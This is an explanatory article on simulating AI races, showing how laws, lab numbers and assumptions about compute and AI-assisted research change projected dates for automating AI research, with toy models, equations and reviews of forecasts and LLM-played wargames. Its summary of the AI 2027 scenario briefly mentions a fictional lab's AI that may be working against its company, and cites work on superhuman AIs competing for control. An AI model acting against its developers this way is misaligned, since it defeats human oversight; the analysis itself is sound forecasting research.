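# Simulating the AI race under different assumptions: how regulation, the number of labs and foreign competition change projected AI timelines

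## What it means to rerun a simulated AI race with one thing changed

A simulated AI race is a model, usually a computer program, of companies and governments competing to develop artificial intelligence over time. Researchers use such models to study AI timelines, the dates by which AI systems might reach particular abilities. The most important ability in this work is automating AI research, because a company whose AI could replace its researchers might then improve that AI much faster than people can. The leading companies, or "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build such AI, and Chinese companies are competing with them.

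If the United States regulated these labs more strictly, how many months later would AI automate its own research? Policymakers now face that question. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anyone who wants to pace it needs some idea of how long a given rule would delay it.

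The world will develop this technology only once, under one set of laws, so no experiment can measure how stricter regulation would change the date. Comparing countries helps little, since the few countries with leading labs differ in chips, money and talent as well as in law. An analyst can instead simulate the race, then change only the law and run the simulation again. The difference between the two dates applies to the simulated race, and it is much harder to establish whether it also applies to the real one.

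### One race, run twice

The race below is invented and far too simple to take seriously, but it has all the parts of a working simulator. Its *actors* are one government and two labs, Alder and Birch. Each lab has a capability score, which starts at 40 for Alder and 35 for Birch. A lab that reaches 100 has automated AI research. The *milestone date* is the quarter in which the first lab reaches 100.

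The *progress model* turns effort into capability. A lab would gain 10 points a quarter if it put all its computing power into research, and proportionally less if it put in less. Once a lab's score is above 70, its own AI helps with the research and doubles that gain. The program then tosses one coin each quarter for both labs, adding 2 points to each lab's score for heads and subtracting 2 for tails.

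The *decision model* determines what the actors do. Here it is a written rule that a lab puts 80% of its computing power into research while its rival is within 15 points, and 50% otherwise. The government enforces whatever law the analyst has chosen, and that law is the *input*. The *baseline*, the case the analyst compares every change with, has no law. In the alternative, a lab with a score above 60 may put at most 40% of its computing power into research. Both thresholds apply to scores at the start of the quarter.

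A *run* is one simulated history from start to finish. The *seed* is a number that fixes the random draws, so the same seed always gives the same draws. Here are two runs with the same seed.

| Quarter | Coin | Alder, no law | Birch, no law | Alder, with law | Birch, with law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| 1 | heads | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | tails | 56 | 51 | 56 | 51 |
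| 3 | tails | 62 | 57 | 62 | 57 |
| 4 | heads | 72 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| 5 | heads | 90 | 77 | 74 | 73 |
| 6 | tails | **104** | 91 | 80 | 79 |
| 7 | heads | | | 90 | 89 |
| 8 | tails | | | 96 | 95 |
| 9 | heads | | | **106** | 105 |

The law moves the milestone from the sixth quarter to the ninth, a delay of nine months. It also lets Birch narrow Alder's lead from five points to one, because Alder crosses 60 points first and the law binds it a quarter before it binds Birch. The builder didn't program this catch-up directly. It results from the rules acting together, and running a simulation can reveal such effects. The size of the delay depends much more on figures the builder typed in, including the 40%.

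Holding the seed fixed matters because luck also affects the date. If every toss comes up tails, the race without the law takes eight quarters instead of six, so an analyst who compared a lucky run with an unlucky one would mistake some of the luck for an effect of regulation. A single pair of runs is not enough, because the law's effect also depends on the seed. With tails throughout, the law delays the milestone from the eighth quarter to the thirteenth, a delay of fifteen months compared with nine under the first seed. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on simulated online communities, likewise recommends running simulations in pairs, with and without the intervention, from the same starting state, and repeating them often enough to estimate how likely an outcome is in each case. The simulator's *sensitivity* to the law is how far the milestone date moves across many such pairs.

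### Forecasts, scenarios and sensitivity results

Readers often take a result such as "the law delays the milestone by nine months" as a prediction, so it helps to distinguish several kinds of statement about the same date.

A *forecast* is about the world. It gives a date or a probability, and events will show whether it was a good one. Forecasters who use a model often adjust its output before they put their names to it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, reports the two separately. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland put the median date for an "automated coder" about a year and a half later than the group's model did. (The median is the date by which the odds are even. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers.)

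A *scenario* is one detailed story. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly, but scenario writers accept this because detail forces them to consider questions they could skip if they only gave a probability. Some groups write a set of stories to cover more ground. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the think tank CFG took nine yes-or-no questions about the future, formed all 512 combinations of answers, discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, which it describes as "not predictive". The discarded combinations included those in which rivalry between the US and China escalates without automated AI research. That may be a sensible judgment, but readers can't treat a link between rivalry and automation in the remaining scenarios as a finding, because the team built it in.

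A *conditional forecast* predicts what will happen if something else does. Forecasters easily slip into making one, sometimes without telling their readers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about whether they were predicting actual dates or dates in a world where nobody slows AI down. They had not thought much about the distinction, and some of them had been assuming no slowdown. They settled on dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Their newest forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is also conditional. It puts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and does not cover what a slowdown would do. A superhuman AI researcher arrives at roughly the point when a company would choose AI researchers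 alone over the best human researchers without AI, which is close to the milestone in the opening question.

A *sensitivity result* describes how a model's output changes when an input changes. The nine months above are an example, and would be a correct one even if the model were absurd. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* provides a more serious example. It reran the group's equation-based AI Futures Model with legal limits on how labs may use their computing power. In one version, labs could use only 5% of that power for research on new capabilities.

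Conditional forecasts and sensitivity results are easy to confuse because both contain an "if". Someone forecasting the milestone date if regulation turns out strict has to consider why it turned out strict. Perhaps AI advanced so fast that it frightened legislators. Futures with strict laws could then have earlier milestones than futures without them, even though every one of those laws slowed the labs down. To get a sensitivity result, an analyst sets the law by hand, independently of what would normally cause it, and so measures only its later effects.

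For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs in which AI was already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, which is how they interpreted a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Filtering runs by evidence is a reasonable way to improve a forecast, but it doesn't show what a different law would have done to any of those runs.

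### From tabletop games to language models

Before AI races were simulated by programs, people played them out in tabletop exercises such as Intelligence Rising. Participants take the parts of company heads and officials, and a facilitator works out the consequences of their choices. Human players bring motives and surprises that no programmer thought to include, but each run takes hours. Players who repeat the game under a stricter law also remember the first round, so the law isn't the only difference between the two runs.

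With an equation model, by contrast, an analyst can change any number and rerun the model thousands of times with almost no effort. In one such model from 2020, Ajeya Cotra, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when enough computing power would exist to match reference points such as the computation done by a human brain. Her median estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was about 2050. Tom Davidson later modelled what happens once AI systems start contributing to AI research. The weakness of these models is that their inputs are uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that in Davidson's model uncertain guesses about the pace and ceiling of research automation "dominate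 the output". Sensitivity runs, which vary the inputs, are useful partly because they show which guesses affect the result most.

Since 2024, researchers have had language models play the actors in simulations, to try to get human-like decisions for the cost of running a program. Snow Globe (2024) runs text-based wargames. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play the users, developers and regulators of AI, but left market competition between developers for later work. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) has four models each play the lab that made it.

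The clearest example of changing one thing is a simulation of the Cuban missile crisis rather than an AI race. *From Script to Stage* (2025) replayed the thirteen days of the crisis with language models, then forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Fighting broke out between the 23rd and 24th of October, and the outcome changed to a limited conflict. This result is hard to interpret because language models are trained on many accounts of 1962 in which a harder line leads to war, and the simulated escalation might reflect those accounts as much as any logic of the crisis.

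Language models also differ from the people they stand in for. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading models choose more extreme policies than people do in a stylised AI race. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that groups of simulated agents drift toward consensus where real people would keep disagreeing. Enthusiasm for the method has sometimes exceeded its results. Jonas, Echo and colleagues argue that forecasters rely too heavily on single storylines and should simulate many futures instead. Their tables give precise percentages for two imaginary societies, but they note above the tables that none of the cases come from real simulations.

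### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI race, was published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors. It follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent month by month. OpenBrain fully automates coding in March 2027 and has a superhuman AI researcher by August. In October a leaked memo reveals that its newest system may be working against the company, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the lab. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which development continues at close to full speed, and a "slowdown" ending, in which development slows.

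Two endings from one starting point cannot serve as a run and its rerun, partly because they split too late. Both the automation of coding and the superhuman AI researcher arrive before October, so their dates are identical in the two versions. The way the endings were written is a deeper problem. The race ending came first and followed what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was then written by asking what would most likely lead to humans staying in control, so the outcome was chosen before the path to it. In a simulator, the rules are fixed and the outcome follows from them. Nothing in the text determines what a somewhat weaker or earlier intervention would have done, so finding out would require a third ending.

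AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* retells the race with three dominant American labs but keeps the original timeline by design, so it cannot show whether having more labs would make the milestones arrive sooner.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario, "to prevent misunderstandings", stating that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. The 2027 in the title had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode because the possible dates extend much further after the most likely year than before it. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Co-author Scott Alexander explained at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the story stayed in 2027 because this was still Kokotajlo's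 most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

As the AI Futures Project complained in early 2026, several newspapers nonetheless presented 2027 as a confident prediction, then compared that modal year with later medians and overstated how much later the forecasts had become. The forecasts have since moved earlier, though the story's own dates have not changed. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 followed in November.

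A scenario's predictions can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But this kind of check can only test the branch that actually happens. Even if everything in the race ending came true, that would be no evidence of how long a stricter law would have delayed it.

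### Where the nine months came from

A simulator does produce the missing branch, but it does so from its builder's choices, which deserve the same suspicion as a storyteller's. The results for Alder and Birch change, for example, if a lab's AI starts helping with research above 60 points instead of 70, a threshold that no legislator controls. With the first seed, the race without the law still ends in the sixth quarter, but the race with the law now ends in the eighth, because a lab under the limit has its AI's help from the beginning. The delay falls from nine months to six, even though the law is the same.

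How to interpret a reported shift depends on which part of the simulator produced it and whether another reasonable simulator would produce it too. The shift could come from the law itself, the equation for progress, the rule that had both labs spending 80% of their computing power on research, or a lucky series of coin tosses. Another simulator might assume that AI speeds up research sooner, or might replace the 80% rule with human players or language models, which can respond to a law in ways the rule can't. If that simulator gave a delay of two months, or of twenty, the original nine-month delay would mostly reflect the choices of the person who built the first simulator.

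## Turning decisions into dates: the model of AI progress

The law in the race between Alder and Birch delayed the milestone only by changing one number in the progress model, the share of computing power that went into research. Every other input also affects the date only by changing quantities in that model. A new competitor or a foreign threat may change the labs' decisions, but the date stays the same unless those decisions change one of these quantities.

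Some models of AI progress have no quantity that a law or a rival could change. METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An analyst can draw a line through past time horizons, extend it, and read off the date at which it reaches, say, one month. Time is the only variable in that calculation, so no law can change the forecast date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the same METR trend but adds the growth of computing power ("compute"), the size of the research staff, and AI's contribution to its own development. The group added these to improve its forecast, but they also give the model inputs that a law or a rival could change.

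### What counts as reaching the milestone

Before running a simulation, the analyst has to choose which milestone to forecast, because milestones that sound alike can have very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of all occupations.

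The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term AGI for this reason and defines its milestones by what a company could do with the AI. An automated coder working alone must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's compute. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the top human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, on 1% of the compute. The compute limits exclude an AI that could do the work only by using the whole data centre. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

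The definition also needs to specify whose AI counts. If a law binds only American labs and a Chinese lab reaches the milestone first, the delay attributed to the law depends on whether the definition counts the first lab anywhere or the first American lab.

Some runs never reach the milestone before the simulation stops. With Lifland's settings, one run in ten of the December 2025 model had still not automated coding by 2062. Leaving such runs out can reverse the result. Here are five invented pairs of runs from a simulation that stops in 2040:

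| Pair | Milestone without the law | Milestone with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 4 | 2032 | not by 2040 |
| 5 | 2036 | not by 2040 |

The law delays the milestone in all five pairs of runs. But the average date among finished runs is 2031 without the law and about eight months earlier with it, because the two slowest runs don't finish under the law and are left out of the average. Assigning unfinished runs the simulation's end date, 2040, doesn't solve the problem, because the apparent delay would then grow if the simulation ran until 2060.

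The median avoids this. It moves from 2030 to 2032, and to compute it the analyst only needs to know that the two unfinished runs come later than 2032. The analyst should also report the share of unfinished runs, which rises from none to 40%. A survival curve gives more detail by plotting the share of runs that have not yet reached the milestone in each year. At the end of 2035 that share is 20% without the law and 40% with it. If more than half the runs are unfinished, the analyst can say only that the median lies beyond 2040, but can still compare an earlier point, such as the date by which a quarter of runs have finished.

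### From compute to capability

Most progress models that do respond to decisions have the same core. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a version compact enough to work by hand, which he built for a game between racing labs. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The lab's progress depends on four things:

1. Its total compute, K, grows exponentially. In Gan's calibration it doubles every six months.
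2. The lab gives a share of that compute, x, to research on new capabilities. The rest serves customers or goes to safety research.
3. Returns diminish. The pace of progress depends on research compute raised to a power, ε (epsilon), which Gan sets at 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles the pace.
4. AI helps with the research. A factor φ(F) (phi) multiplies the pace and grows with capability. By the end, a given amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

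Put together, the rate at which capability rises is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

A limit on research changes x, and a limit on chips changes K. A frightened government might raise x. The simulated lab learns nothing from its rivals, so a law requiring every lab to publish its discoveries would have no effect unless the builder added a term for it. The equation also leaves out sudden new ideas and shortages of training data.

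Earlier models used the same ingredients in more detail. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, a later one by the research group Epoch AI, divide AI research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. The share of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine how quickly software becomes more efficient. "Effective compute" is software efficiency multiplied by the compute used in training, and AGI arrives when it reaches a requirement based on the human brain. Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040. According to AI Futures Project, using newer data on compute and software in the same equations moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

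### The AI Futures Model and what moves its dates

The AI Futures Model bases its forecasts on a benchmark instead of the human brain. It estimates when coding will be automated by extrapolating METR's time horizons against effective compute, rather than calendar time, up to a horizon that the modellers guess would be enough for an automated coder. The model allows growth in compute and staff to differ from past rates, and AI assistance to speed up progress. It then tracks AI's research taste until all of AI research is automated, and estimates how fast such AI improves itself. Each forecaster supplies a range for every uncertain parameter, and the program draws from those ranges thousands of times. The modellers say that data support only some of the values and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

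They tested several of these choices by changing one at a time. The shape of the time-horizon trend had the largest effect. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Switching to a plain exponential made his date for the automated coder five years later, 2034. The exponential version gave 2030 with a doubling time of about four months, which fitted the more recent data.

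At median settings, the earlier version of the model, used for *AI 2027*, predicted a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The new version predicted it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years' difference to a smaller contribution from AI before the milestone. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and it had overestimated how much half-capable AI would help, partly because of a bug. About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, another from the need for compute to run experiments, and the last from new parameter estimates. The group says that these modelling improvements changed its views more than the new evidence did.

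The pace of progress after AI has automated its own research is even less certain. In the median case, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. A simplified version of the model by METR's Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, uses only eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Most of the detail in the full model may therefore matter little for the date, although the two models could share the same mistake because one is based on the other.

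These results all concern the date itself. An analyst studying a law needs to know how the *delay* it causes changes when such assumptions change, and Gan's equation is simple enough to show this.

### What it costs to halve research

Suppose a lab keeps its research share constant throughout. Dividing the equation by φ(F) leaves only research compute on the right. Summing the left side from F = 0 to F = 1 then gives a total that depends on the technology alone, so a slow lab and a fast lab must accumulate the same amount of research effort. For a lab that arrives after T months, that effort is

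(xK₀)^ε × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

where K₀ is the compute it starts with and γ (gamma) is ε times the growth rate of compute. Call the baseline share x₀ and the baseline arrival T₀. Setting the two labs' efforts equal gives Gan's formula:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

In the baseline, half of all compute goes to research, and progress from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative. A rule that cuts the research share from 50% to 25% adds about four months. With compute doubling every six months and ε at 0.5, research capacity doubles every twelve months, so e^(γT₀) is 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.83. Subtracting 1 gives 1.83, multiplying by the square root of 2 to account for the halved share gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months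 to grow by that factor.

Compute growth is uncertain, so it is worth repeating the calculation with slower growth. Each time, the analyst first refits the model so that the baseline still takes 18 months, the figure the model is supposed to reproduce.

| Growth of compute | Arrival at the full research share | Arrival at half the share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
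| Doubles every 12 months | 18 months | 23.4 months | 5.4 months |
| None | 18 months | 25.5 months | 7.5 months |

The same rule causes a delay of 4 to 7.5 months, depending on one assumption about compute. All three models produce the same 18-month baseline, so we can't choose between them by how well they reproduce it.

Growth in compute shortens the delay because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. If compute doubles every six months, half of the compute available six months from now equals all of today's. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by at most six months in this model, however much research is needed. This limit follows directly from the assumption about compute growth, but a reader who saw only the output of a large simulation might mistake it for a finding about regulation.

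Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the lab does, but a strict law might deter investors and slow that growth. If the law slowed compute growth to one doubling a year, the model would not need refitting, because the baseline without the law would keep its faster growth. The same equation then gives an arrival at 28.7 months, a delay of 10.7 months. Slower compute growth alone would delay arrival by 4.5 months and halving research alone by 4.1, so the combined delay is about two months longer than the sum of the separate delays. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

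More surprisingly, the formula does not contain φ. If a rule applies from start to finish, the delay is the same whether AI speeds up research tenfold or not at all, as long as the baseline still takes 18 months. The strength of AI's help matters a good deal when a rule starts partway through, as most real laws would. In the race between Alder and Birch, the law started at 60 points, and the delay fell from nine months to six when AI began helping earlier.

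### What happened to the calibration in 2026

A progress model is fitted to the data available at the time. For the AI Futures Model, the most important data were METR's time horizons. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on METR's older set of tasks. Much of that change came from the choice of tasks, since the two estimates covered largely the same AI models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That doubling time is a little shorter than the four months Kokotajlo had tried as an alternative, and about half of METR's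 original estimate.

The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November pace, that is a little over four months of progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the error is far larger for real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds on its own research tasks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the same pace.

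A second set of data covers pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be a useful assistant. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

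Putting that factor of seven straight into a progress model would be a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved greatly through later training. Kaplan (2026), who adds Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that loss does not capture later training. The break may also be a one-time event. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of research gains at once. If so, a model fitted to the new slope would treat that catch-up as something that happens every year.

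The evidence that surprised the AI Futures Project most was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into the 1.7-fold speed-up that they used to filter their runs. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion. If the equations are wrong, filtering doesn't fix them, and the surviving runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the group also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast dates moved later again. Other modellers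 can't easily do better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Google DeepMind's account in October was quite different. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some components. Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if that help grew quickly in between, or if it sped up some steps while others still limited overall progress. The labs may also differ, in which case a simulator that gives every lab the same φ is wrong about at least one of them.

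The acceleration at Anthropic also has a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's judgment that AI is the main cause deserves more weight, because METR had far better access to Anthropic than either. But the case that progress is faster than the 2025 calibrations assumed is much stronger than the case for any particular value of φ.

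### Why an old baseline distorts the delay

Some errors in a stale calibration make the projected dates wrong but leave the difference between them roughly intact. If METR's horizons are all too long by the same factor, the runs with and without the law both finish too early, and much of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one date from the other. This works only if both runs use the same calibration. Comparing a baseline from an old calibration with a run that includes the law under a new one could easily make the law appear to speed AI up.

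Other errors, such as misjudging the speed of AI progress, do not cancel out. In Gan's formula, a rule that halves research adds 4.1 months to a period of progress that would otherwise take 18 months. If that period would really take nine months, the rule adds 2.7 months, and if it would take 36, the rule adds 5.4. A model that underestimates the speed of AI progress will therefore overestimate the delay this rule causes.

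When a rule takes effect partway through development, the delay it causes also depends on what caused the recent acceleration. Suppose labs must halve their research share when capability reaches the halfway mark, F = 0.5. With Gan's tenfold φ, a lab at full speed reaches that mark after about 15 of its 18 months, and the rule delays arrival by only 1.1 months. If AI gave no help at all, the lab would reach it after about 11 months, and the delay would be 2.2 months. So modellers who agree on when AI would arrive without such a law could still differ by a factor of two on its effect, depending on whether they rely on METR's findings at Anthropic or on Google's report.

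The largest distortion comes from laws with a starting date. If a milestone is 18 months away, a rule that halves research after twelve months delays it by two months. If the milestone is only nine months away, the rule has no effect because it starts too late. Forecasts moved by more than this nine-month difference during 2026. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the AI Futures Model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, so a law taking effect in January 2028 would have had almost three years to slow the median run. In the runs that Lifland and colleagues kept in November 2026, the median for the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, was February 2027, so the same law would not delay that milestone in more than half of those runs.

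## Choosing who plays the labs and governments

A progress model calculates dates from decisions, so a simulation also needs a way to make those decisions. In the race between Alder and Birch, a written rule set each lab's research spending, and the law delayed the milestone by nine months. If the labs instead know that the limit applies above 60 points, and put everything into research until then, Alder reaches 100 in the seventh quarter rather than the ninth with the same coin tosses. The delay shrinks to three months, although the law and the technology are the same. Real executives might well think of rushing, but labs that follow the written rule never rush because the builder left that response out.

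### Four kinds of decision model

Analysts can write rules, solve for a game-theoretic equilibrium, recruit people or prompt language models.

| Decision model | What it assumes | Cost and number of runs | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Actors react only in ways the builder listed | Usually under a second each, so thousands of runs | Actors never find a response the builder didn't think of |
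| Equilibrium | Each actor knows its payoffs and chooses the best reply to the others | One solution for each set of inputs | A small change in payoffs can flip everyone's behaviour at once |
| Human players | Participants decide as real executives and officials would | Hours of many people's time, so often only a handful of runs | Luck and the choice of participants can dominate the result |
| Language models | A model trained on human writing decides roughly as people do | From under a minute to much longer, so dozens or hundreds of runs | Fluent reasoning can hide habits peculiar to one model |

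Written rules can still produce surprising behaviour. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can operate. Across 816 runs in three batches, the firms crowded closer to the limit when the rule was precise enough for a computer to check than when it was vague. The paper claims only that its assumptions about firms are enough to produce this behaviour, which is the most a rule-based simulation can show. Sometimes the builder has to adjust a rule to get any activity at all. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulated an economy of firms adopting AI. Because the researchers calibrated the score at which rule-following firms buy insurance to keep the market from collapsing to zero, the existence of a market in those runs is not a finding.

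In an equilibrium, no actor can do better by changing only its own strategy. An analyst who solves for one doesn't have to guess how a lab would react to a law, because the reaction follows from the lab's goals. But the mathematics is manageable only if the race is simple. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest between two identical players, and takes as given how fast they learn to make AI safe. An analyst would need a different model to study how a leader responds to a weaker rival.

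A simulation with human players doesn't require a theory of what labs want, but such players are scarce. RAND's report on its Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play senior US security officials, draws on four runs. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. This many exercises can help discover what people might do, but they are far too few to measure how many months a law adds to AI timelines, especially if different people play each time.

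Language models take fewer resources than human players, though how many depends on how much the models deliberate. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, report that their program finishes a simple exercise in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes twenty minutes or more. By contrast, in Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games, or about 37,000 words a game.

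### From free text to a fixed menu

Hogan and Brennen's program, Snow Globe, was an early design for open-ended games. Each player describes in ordinary language what it would do, and another language model, acting as moderator, combines the plans into a story of what happens next. The moderator is told to "include unexpected consequences." In one test, the leaders of two invented countries disputed a province. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, 4 of 20 when one was a hawk, and 14 of 20 when both were hawks.

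Hogan and Brennen take this as evidence that personalities affect outcomes in the simulation. Personalities do affect them, but the direction of the result was largely predictable because the hawks were instructed to pursue their goals even if that meant war. The moderator is a bigger obstacle to measuring an effect. It sometimes repeated itself or made up plans that no player had stated, and an analyst comparing two laws can't easily separate the effect of the made-up plans from the effect of the laws.

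Ghiberdic and Zoe L chose a more structured design for the AI race simulation they published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each lab has computing power, money and influence. It also has four scores for its values, such as tolerance of risk. The United States and China have similar scores, but no model plays them. One turn covers a year:

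1. The program adds to each country's computing power and applies any event scheduled for that year, such as a tariff on AI hardware.
2. Each lab's model reasons in writing and proposes up to two of seven actions, without knowing what the others will propose. It can buy computing power, speed up its country's construction of infrastructure, invest money, build influence, publish a narrative that shifts someone's values, reduce a competitor's influence, or lobby its government. Labs can also send each other short messages.
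3. A jury of three language models checks the proposals against the lab's resources and values. A lab can revise twice before it loses its turn.
4. The program carries out the actions. If the labs in a country request more computing power than is available, it scales their requests down.
5. A second jury gives the world a "Universal Prosperity Score" and gives each lab an alignment score for its conduct that year.
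6. A third jury adjusts the values of the two countries, by at most five points on a scale of 100.

Every jury includes Claude, GPT and Gemini, so DeepSeek is the only one of the four labs without its own model among the judges. This matters for interpreting the scores, but it can't by itself explain why Claude improved most relative to its starting point, since GPT and Gemini had the same advantage.

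A lab's overall score is a weighted sum of its alignment score and a resource score, which counts computing power, money and influence about equally. In an invented example, Lab A scores 80 for resources and 40 for alignment, while Lab B scores 50 for resources and 80 for alignment. Lab A wins by 72 to 56 if resources carry 80% of the weight, but loses by 48 to 74 if alignment does.

Ghiberdic and Zoe L ran dozens of three-year games and found that changing the weights "heavily influenced outcomes". The labs bought computing power and invested when resources had more weight, and they communicated more honestly and held back in the race for computing power when alignment had more weight. An analyst can't use this simulation to find out whether competition makes labs race, because the builders' choice of weights largely determines the answer.

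The games also included shocks. A breakthrough in alignment research led to more transparency, and partial nationalisation led labs to consolidate resources. Ghiberdic and Zoe L call these patterns preliminary and say more and longer runs are needed.

### What the simulation would need to produce a date

The simulation outputs scores for prosperity and alignment. It has no variable for how capable a lab's AI is, so it can't show when AI would reach a milestone such as automating AI research.

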